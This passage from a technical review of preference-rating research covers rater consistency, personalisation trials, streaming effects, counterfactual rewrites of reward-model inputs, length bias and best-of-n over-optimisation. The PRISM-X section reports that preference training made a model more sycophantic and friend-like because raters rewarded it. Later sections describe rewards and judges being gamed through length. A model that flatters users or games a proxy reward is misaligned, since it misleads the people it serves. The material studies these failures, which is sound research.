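So far this discussion has assumed that a rating expresses some preference, however fleeting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often does not. They draw on decades of survey research, in which people answer questions about which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They distinguish four kinds of rating:

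- Non-attitudes come from people with no preference, who answer because the task requires it.
- Constructed preferences depend on what the rater happens to notice at the time.
- Measurement artefacts result from confusion about the task or a flaw in it.
- Genuine preferences stay much the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

On this view, before developers decide how to combine conflicting ratings, they should find out whether the raters hold different values or have no opinion. Developers can try to serve both raters only if each has a preference.

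The evidence comes from people who rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one participant scored the same exchange of greetings ("Hello", followed by an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases by hand, 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

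Those percentages do not measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. Among all 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, 136 (20%) had scores that far apart, so ratings were reasonably consistent for four in five pairs. The paper also reports an average gap of 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so many small gaps.

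Scores can also change when preferences do not. PRISM participants rated up to four responses side by side, on a slider that did not display numbers. The same plain greeting might get 100 beside three worse ones and 50 beside a warmer one. Such shifts in the overall level do not affect regressions that compare responses within a conversation.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, avoids this difficulty because its annotators scored the harmfulness of individual prompts. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. For pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

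Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results as well as adding noise. But the pattern may simply arise because strict annotators, who score nearly every prompt close to 100, have little room to vary and so look consistent even if they pay little attention. Comparing annotators with similar average scores would help separate the two explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

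The PRISM regressions test the argument more broadly. If most ratings were arbitrary, the average weights would be close to zero, people would not differ in lasting ways, and earlier comments would not predict later ratings. All three predictions fail for length. Its average weight is about 18 times its standard error, the differences between people are far larger than chance would produce, and people who had asked for shorter answers later rewarded length less.

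But a rater might not endorse the preference that a stable weight suggests. A participant with no opinion about two greetings still has to move the sliders, and may habitually go by length because it is easy to see. That habit would produce a stable weight and help predict future ratings even if the person didn't want longer greetings. The variation between conversations also fits the idea that people partly construct their preferences as they rate. The strongest evidence that the length weight reflects what people want comes from their own requests, which predict only a small part of the weight.

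In future datasets, developers could show each rater a few pairs twice, in a different order or with slightly different wording, to estimate how much of a weight comes from consistent judgments. Most large preference datasets have no such repeats.

### Training a model on each person's ratings

Personalisation looks valuable in the Arena estimates. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that generates answers from ten language models and shows the user the best one. When the service knew only the prompt, its choice beat the strongest single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a predicted 54% of comparisons. When it also knew the user's tastes, the predicted figure was 65%. The researchers calculated these figures from the fitted weights and collected no new votes. The figures assume that each user's tastes stay fixed, so they will be too high if part of the estimated spread in tastes is variation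 within the same person.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation by inviting PRISM participants back in 2025. Without knowing which version was which, 530 people from 52 countries compared four versions of Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta. The first was the standard model. The researchers trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings, using a method that makes preferred responses more likely without first fitting a separate reward model. The third, the personalised version, had the same kind of training plus a short list of learned numbers representing each participant's tastes. For the fourth, the researchers left the weights unchanged and described the participant in the prompt.

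| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the standard model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the participant's own ratings and everyone else's | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the participant in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's ratings provided about three-quarters of the improvement. Personalisation added 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and its advantage in first choices was of borderline statistical significance. Similarly, personal information improved predictions only slightly in the original PRISM data. The gain from pooled ratings also shows that they contain enough shared preference to improve a model for people in many countries, which would be surprising if most of the ratings were non-attitudes.

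When Kirk and colleagues described the participant in the prompt, using only demographics or a summary of the person's past conversations, real people judged the answers less favorably. The prompted versions also wrote the shortest answers, which accounts for much of the penalty. Fradkin and colleagues predicted that a similar approach would win 68% of comparisons, but their prompts stated a simulated user's tastes for features such as links and tables, and they scored the results with the same fitted model that had supplied those tastes.

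Length had a large effect in this experiment too. Both trained versions' first answers averaged 71 characters longer than those of the other two, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the personalised version still did better than the standard model, but the lead of the version trained on everyone's ratings shrank more than the personalised version's lead did.

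Training also made the model more sycophantic and more inclined to present itself as a friend. On ten-point scales scored by a language model, these traits rose by 0.50 and 0.63 points respectively. Participants gave higher ratings for both. With length and the other measured traits held fixed, each point of sycophancy added 2.2 points to a conversation's rating. Answers also became more specific to the user's situation, which is easier to defend, and each point of specificity raised ratings twice as much as a point of sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people enjoy in a short conversation may be bad for them over time.

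Meanwhile, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But these stated wishes were a poor guide to particular choices. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, wishes and values, and asked it to rank the four conversations as that person would. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time, which limits how accurate any model of their individual tastes could appear.

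## Experiments that change one feature at a time

Regressions analyze responses as they are, but an experimenter can change one feature of a response and see whether people's choices, or a reward model's scores, change with it. Changing only that feature is hard, because making an answer more confident can add claims and making it longer can add information. The more the two versions differ in these other ways, the harder it is to attribute a change in choices or scores to the intended feature.

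### Identical answers, delivered differently

The closest match is a study that varied how answers were delivered but kept the words the same. Chatbots normally stream an answer, showing the text as the model writes it. In March 2026, Compar:IA began to skip streaming for some repeated prompts. When a visitor opened with a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either streamed a new answer from that model or showed the stored one in a fraction of a second.

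Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that stored answers won 22% of decisive votes against fresh ones. Among answers to the same prompt, appearing at once lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). Across 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways, the same text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. These effects are much larger than the gain of 2.6 percentage points from one standard deviation more bold text on the same site.

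Each comparison makes up for a weakness in the other. The random draw makes the two groups of visitors alike, but a stored answer and a new one from the same model can differ in wording. The 265 texts match word for word, but the site had to stream each one once before it could replay it, so chance did not decide who saw which version. The two estimates are nearly the same size, so neither weakness is likely to explain the result.

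Voters also called the same text less complete and more superficial, and more often called it incorrect, when it appeared all at once. They explained their choices by the content, although it had not changed. A rater's complaint about missing content therefore does not necessarily mean that something was missing. Voters may have seen less effort behind an instant answer, or text that appears gradually may be easier to read. The votes fit both explanations.

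Waiting, as distinct from streaming, had a positive weight in Scale AI's regression for SEAL Showdown. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied waiting separately, using days when the companies that run the models were congested. Congestion makes one answer arrive more slowly than another of the same length from the same model, for reasons unrelated to the question. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers did not win detectably more votes, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. However, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 points, an effect that votes don't measure.

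Scale AI's users therefore probably weren't rewarding the wait itself. They were more likely rewarding the extra reasoning that can cause a long wait, since congestion slows an answer without improving it. Some doubt remains because the platforms have different users and because a pause before the first word may affect people differently from slow writing. In a laboratory study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, people who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin rated it as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did.

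### Words that language models overuse

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters could have taught language models to overuse words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They first had two versions of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, continue the same 9,853 biomedical abstracts. One version had only learned to continue text, while the other was also trained on instructions and human preferences. The first used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the second 51.4 times.

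The second version wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward kept those between 90 and 110 words long and dropped any that contained one of 21 well-known giveaways, such as "realm". They scored each remaining abstract for overused words, giving more weight to words whose frequency had risen more between the two versions of Llama. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts from the same list of keywords and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 105 words and the low-scoring ones 104.

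The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in such regions. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, 4,039 choices remained. People chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4% of the time, a difference of about 0.10 in log-odds. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large if every choice were independent. But the choices covered only 30 pairs of abstracts, with about 135 choices per pair, so the result is stronger evidence about those pairs than about overused words in general.

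The design controls length well but content less well, because the two abstracts in a pair are written separately from the same keywords and can make different claims. A single use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, while the average gap between paired abstracts is only 5.5, so some pairs may differ by just one or two flagged words but also in many other ways. Swapping the flagged words for synonyms within one abstract would better isolate their effect. If the preference is real, RLHF could amplify it even though it is small.

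### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how confident and complex an answer sounded. They gave five language models, including Llama 2, either no style instruction or a hidden instruction to write authoritatively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language. The models produced 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

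The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones. But the researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, and the true error rate was about twice as high in the authoritative ones. Complex language made little difference to the errors crowdworkers noticed.

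The researchers' 300 answers include only about 60 per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is 22 points for authoritative answers and 5 for cautious ones. By a rough calculation, the difference between those gaps is about twice its standard error. Neither style differs clearly from the default answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that tone affects perceived accuracy, but it can't show whether a confident tone makes people miss errors or a cautious one makes people look for them.

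The models wrote each answer from scratch, so content changed along with tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' checks adjust for differences in how many answers contained errors, but they can't adjust for differences in how easy the errors were to spot. The two styles also overlapped, since people rated simple answers as less assertive.

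Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this part of the study is not an experiment, and people may call an answer assertive because they think it is good. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar halo effect in an earlier round with 900 answers. Annotators marked an answer as factually wrong more often when it answered a different question, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. In the same round, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did, perhaps partly because raters missed some of the errors.

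Later votes on newer models support only part of this picture. Both Caoui and Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena's voters penalised tentative wording but did not reward assertiveness. Similarly, in Hosking and colleagues' quality ratings, cautious answers scored worst, while authoritative ones scored only slightly better than the default.

### Rewriting a response and scoring it again

To test a neural reward model, researchers take a set of responses, ask a language model to change one attribute and nothing else, and compare the scores. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

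$$E\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $x$ is the prompt, and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the attribute.

However, language models rarely change only one feature when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant, which should not affect a reward model's score. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling.

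| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points. RATE instead uses GPT-4o to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the vowel, and compares the last two rows. Both have clean spelling, so RATE correctly estimates an effect of zero.

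Reber and colleagues repeated this test with more and more typos. The estimate from a single rewrite and a simple comparison of average rewards both moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. They then replaced the reward model with a classifier of review sentiment, whose output should not depend on length, and selected sets of about 9,000 reviews in which length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. RATE's estimate for length remained near zero even when every positive review was long and every negative one short. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

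RATE estimated much smaller effects of length on the scores of leading 2024 reward models than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may have come from other differences between the responses. One of the models was an attempt to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier one. RATE showed less improvement than the simple comparison did, and signs that the newer model might penalise complexity instead.

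### Side effects that a second rewrite keeps

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average assumes that the rewriter's side effects are equally likely whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute. Spelling corrections meet the first condition because GPT-4o fixes typos either way, but changes in meaning often don't.

In one published example, GPT-4o was asked to make a text more negative. The text listed what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do, and GPT-4o changed this to "is unable to". The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. RATE counts the entire drop as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version said the opposite of the original. A reward model that ignored tone and rewarded only accuracy could produce the same numbers.

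Changing length causes a different problem. Another response listed the advantages of solid-state drives in a few rough phrases. A longer rewrite tidied the list and explained the points, and the reward rose from 0.134 to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened that rewrite, the reward fell only to 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite gives an effect of 0.040, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.010. Much of the difference between these estimates may come from the tidier formatting, which RATE is designed to cancel out. But the shortened text also kept some of the added explanation, so the two rewrites differed less in length than the original and the longer rewrite did. A smaller estimate can therefore mean that the method removed a bias or that it tested a smaller change.

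Some attributes also don't apply to every text. When GPT-4o was asked to make the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it added that the clothes might be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples of the rewrites to catch such cases, and used only datasets in which the attribute applied to every text.

### Explaining a single decision

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses rewrites to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. GPT-4o first picks out the words relevant to an attribute, such as clarity, assertiveness or verbosity. It then edits the text around those words, making the winning response worse or the losing response better. Rewriting both responses for each of 15 attributes produces 30 rewrites per pair.

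The reward model then scores each rewrite against the other original response. A rewrite that changes the winner is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. In an example about preparing for school exams, a vaguer version of the winning answer scored lower but still won, while a version that encouraged cheating lost. This suggests that harmlessness mattered more than detail in this decision.

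Jiang and colleagues applied the method to 150 comparisons from each of three datasets, using open reward models with between 0.4 and 1.4 billion parameters. Counting the reversals for each attribute gives a rough profile of a reward model. But a reversal also depends on how close the original scores were, since a trivial edit can reverse a nearly tied pair. The method rewrites only once, so any side effects remain in the result. The method is better suited to investigating a surprising decision than to measuring how much a feature affects the score.

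### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrite to compare the preferences of newer reward models with those of people on the same pairs of responses. They tested five features, with 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, and most of the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote the responses and all the rewrites. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were trained on the same dataset, Skywork. Three paid raters judged each pair, except for the vagueness pairs, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions required expertise.

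| Change to the response | Reward models score the changed version higher | Most raters prefer the changed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More structured | 89.5% | About as often |
| More jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| More agreement with the user | A little less often than people | About 50% |
| Vaguer | About 61% | Much less often |

The raters' percentages leave out ties and split votes, so each covers between 85 and 98 pairs and has a margin of error of about ten points. The gaps for length and jargon are much larger. The reward models did not favour jargon overall, but they chose it more than twice as often as people did. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user had an effect of at most about six points, which an experiment this small would probably miss.

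The length result is evidence against two of the three readings of a length weight given earlier. If raters liked length itself, or took it as a sign of quality, they should have chosen the longer version more than half the time, but they chose it a third of the time. One published rewrite, about exercise, added a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, so the edit did more than pad the text. But the rewrite was also much wordier, and raters may have disliked the clumsy prose. The experiment suggests that people don't want a finished answer stretched out, though they may still prefer a response that is longer because it covers more.

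Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs in which the response with an exaggerated feature was always marked as the worse one. After training on a set of 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness, the models chose longer responses 45.2% of the time and responses with more jargon about 23% of the time, with almost no loss on a general test. On structure, the reward models had already matched people fairly well, disagreeing on 12.6% of pairs, and separate training against structure raised this to 17.3%. The increase could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the correction removed a preference that people share.

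### Lists agree, jargon does not

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection to see whether the training data already contained these preferences. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. The equivalent rate for jargon was 54.4%.

Like the experiment, Movva and colleagues' regression on observed choices in Community Alignment found a strong preference for lists. The agreement makes sense because turning prose into a list can leave the content almost unchanged, so the artificial edit is much like the difference between two ordinary responses. However, the experiment's published instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. If the experiment actually used that instruction, the plain versions may have kept some of their structure.

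Annotators chose the response with jargon slightly more than half the time in the training data, but only 20.9% of the time in the experiment. These results are compatible if raters like expertise but dislike needless jargon. In ordinary data, technical terms tend to appear where they are useful, such as in answers to technical questions, and may come with more expert content. The experiment added them to answers to short, general questions. For example, one rewrite replaced a plain sentence about healthy blood pressure with a phrase about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

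A regression on the training data would therefore probably give jargon a small positive weight. That weight could help predict which response won, but a developer who added technical terms to every answer would make most of them worse. The reward models' rate of 47.5% falls between the two human figures, as one would expect if they had partly learned the association in their training data. The experiment's raters mostly read about everyday subjects, so the results don't show whether specialists dislike technical language in answers to their own questions.

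### How much of a neural reward named features explain

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression to a reward model's scores instead of people's choices. They used 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers call the other 17 "spoiler features", qualities such as eloquence and positive sentiment that a reward model may learn to reward by accident.

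The preprint *SEAL* (2024) studied two versions of a small open reward model with 435 million parameters, one trained on HH-RLHF and other data and one trained only on the other data. It lists the feature weights in points of reward, with the other features held fixed.

| Feature | Before HH-RLHF | After HH-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
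| Positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The weight on harmlessness changed from negative to the largest positive weight, and eloquence became less influential. Coherence and honesty have negative weights, but this probably doesn't mean the model gives higher scores to confused or dishonest answers. These labels overlap with helpfulness and harmlessness, so each weight reflects only the unusual responses that have one quality without the others.

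Revel and colleagues don't report how much of the variation in scores the 19 features together explain. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two intended features, so those labels can't explain the difference in score in those pairs. A finer scale than yes or no might explain more.

Correlations from other studies give a rough idea of how much surface features contribute. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward, so a linear relationship with length accounts for about 28% of the variation in that model's scores. In pairs designed to differ on a given feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in choices. Neither percentage is a causal effect of the feature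 in ordinary responses, and the two can't be added.

To test the weights, Revel and colleagues had Mistral 7B, another language model, reword 1% of the dataset, or about 1,600 pairs. They told it to change only vocabulary and grammar. The reward model agreed with the human choice in 74% of pairs before the rewording and 71% after. The researchers then labelled the new texts and looked for changes associated with new errors.

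Sentiment passed this test. The odds of a new error rose by about 12% when the preferred response lost its positive tone and by about 10% when the rejected response became more positive. Eloquence had no detectable effect, although its weight in the regression was slightly larger than sentiment's. Eloquent responses may have been better in ways that the 19 labels missed, which would inflate the weight. Alternatively, unreliable labels may have hidden a real effect. When two smaller language models labelled a sample of the same data, their labels for eloquence and sentiment had little or no correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's.

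The test also doesn't change one feature at a time. Mistral reworded the texts without targeting a particular feature, and the researchers then checked which labels had changed, so a response that lost its positive tone may have lost other qualities in the same edit. RATE's procedure would give a more direct answer by rewriting a response to be less eloquent and then rewriting that version to be eloquent again.

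## Training and selecting outputs with feature-based rewards

Regression weights describe how features relate to people's choices between existing responses. When a developer trains a language model on the score computed from these weights, or uses the score to pick the best of several drafts, the responses shift towards whatever scores well. If the features capture what people value, quality should rise with the score. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for length.

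### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on Llama 7B, a small language model from Meta, using three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains people's judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack ranks technical answers by their upvotes on Stack Exchange. RLCD contains pairs of replies written by a language model that was instructed to make one better than the other.

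The researchers then repeated the training with a formula in place of the neural reward model:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where len(y) is the number of tokens in the response and $L$ is a target length. The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores 1, and one of 230 scores 0.53. Nothing else about the answer matters. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model stayed in place.

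A panel of 12 simulated annotators, all built on OpenAI language models, compared each version's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Neural reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
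| Length reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the neural one on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the differences between the two are too small to interpret.

RLHF may have mostly taught the model to write longer answers. To test this, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the neural reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain in reward came from better scores at the same length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. These figures don't depend on the simulated annotators, so a biased evaluation can't explain them.

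The other possible explanation is that the evaluation rewarded length. The annotators were language models, and the researchers warn that such judges may favour long answers. But on WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length reward won 56% with shorter answers. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. The drift penalty may explain this, since repetitive padding would move the model far from where it started, while fuller descriptions would not. Without the penalty, most of the gain on RLCD disappeared, although the answers grew longer.

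On this account, the length reward worked because length stood in for content, up to a point. The neural reward produced WebGPT answers about twice as long as those from the length reward, but they did only two points better. In one published example, RLHF with the neural reward added both useful and useless words. When asked which mixture a magnet will separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After RLHF, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added several unnecessary sentences about the other options.

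RLHF can also teach a model something other than writing longer answers, depending on the preference data. The researchers removed preference pairs until longer answers were no more likely to be preferred than shorter ones. On Stack, the model trained on the balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat the standard RLHF version 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. A harmlessness reward model's scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and training on it did not make answers longer.

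### Evaluation that controls for length

AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test in 2023 and 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. The model's score is its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing the length of a model's answers could easily change its score. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

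Their correction is a logistic regression fitted to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(d) + \psi \gamma_x\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's quality relative to the baseline, $d$ is the standardised difference in length, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ sets how much that difficulty counts for each model. Because tanh never exceeds 1, extra words count for less and less. After fitting, the researchers set $d$ to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

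The corrected range for GPT-4 Turbo was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer outputs.

Part of RLHF's apparent progress was therefore probably an artefact of the evaluation. Arena's human voters also favour longer answers. If the correction does improve agreement with them, the most likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than they did.

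The length correction also leaves some room for manipulation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 to obey requests for a given length. Changing the requested length moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to cover the question or too long to read.

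### Picking the best of several drafts

A developer can use a reward model without further training the language model by generating several drafts and returning the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. If the reward depends heavily on length, this method tends to return long drafts even when shorter ones are better.

Suppose a developer fits a linear reward to votes on responses of 50 to 250 words, and it gives 0.01 per word and 0.20 per list item (all numbers here are invented). These weights are accurate within that range. Beyond 250 words, readers lose patience, and each further word lowers a response's value by 0.005. The developer can't learn this from the votes because none of them cover responses that long.

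| Draft | Words | List items | Reward | Value to readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 240 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 420 | 4 | 5.00 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 900 | 0 | 9.00 | −0.75 |

Of the first two drafts, the better one has the higher reward. Adding the third raises the selected draft's reward from 3.00 to 5.00 but lowers its value to readers from 3.00 to 2.45. With all four, the worst draft, at 900 words, has the highest reward. The reward predicts that readers will prefer this draft to the second more than 99% of the time, but they actually prefer it about 2% of the time.

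Over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, can happen without anyone intending it. Selection picks the draft with the highest score, and the highest scores tend to come from extreme values of heavily weighted features. Suppose draft lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 150 words and a standard deviation of 50. The longest of four drafts then averages about 200 words, the longest of 16 about 240, and the longest of 256 about 290, which is outside the range of lengths covered by the votes. Training can go further because it shifts the whole distribution. The WebGPT answers averaged 169 tokens, while those from Singhal and colleagues' trained model averaged 230.

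A linear reward at least lets the developer see the danger. A developer who knows that the votes only cover drafts of up to 250 words can stop giving credit for length at that point. The four rewards then become 1.60, 3.00, 3.30 and 2.50, and selection returns the third draft instead of the fourth. The third draft is still not the best, but the loss is much smaller.

### Compositional preference models

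Features closer to what people care about might remain more reliable when used to select outputs. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* tested this with a reward built from 13 model-scored features and the number of tokens.

A language model first scores each response from 1 to 10 on each feature by answering a separate question, such as whether the response gives enough detail to be helpful. The researchers then standardise the scores and take the difference between the two responses' scores on each feature. Finally, they fit a penalised logistic regression to predict people's choices from these differences.

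The model has two versions, one using scores from GPT-3.5 and the other using scores from Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model from Google. These are the weights on HH-RLHF. The scales for faults run from bad to good, so a high score for "not repetitive" means little repetition.

| Feature | Scored by GPT-3.5 | Scored by Flan-T5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
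| Factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readable, not too technical | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Number of tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Understands the intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
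| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

Detail and factual accuracy each have similar weights in the two versions. Readability changes sign, and consideration of context goes from almost no weight to the largest. The human choices came from the same dataset, so these differences arise from how the two language models score the text and from overlap among the features. "Readable" and "easy to understand" are nearly the same question, so the difference between their weights means little. A large weight on "helpful" also explains little, since the raters were judging helpfulness.

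To measure over-optimisation, the researchers needed a quality score that they could treat as true and compute for thousands of responses. For this "gold" score, they used a neural reward model trained on much more data. They used it to label the preferred response in each of a new set of pairs, fitted each kind of reward model to those labels, and used each fitted model to select the best of up to 256 drafts for each of 100 prompts. If selection works, the gold score of the chosen drafts should keep rising with the number of drafts. The first two columns of figures below show the rank correlation between the average gold score and the fitted model's average score as the number of drafts grows. SHP is a dataset of Reddit replies.

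The last two columns come from a separate test with reward models fitted to the original human choices. Claude 2 compared the best of 16 drafts with a random one from the same 16.

| Reward model | Correlation, HH-RLHF | Correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
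| Standard neural | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Gold | – | – | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because both models use Flan-T5-XL and the same preference data. The compositional version was much more resistant to over-optimisation, probably in part because it fits only 14 weights and so has little capacity to learn chance patterns in the data. Two compositional models fitted to separate halves of the data gave consistent scores with as few as 500 pairs, while standard models differed far more. The gap between fitted and gold scores still grew with the number of drafts for every model, so named features delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

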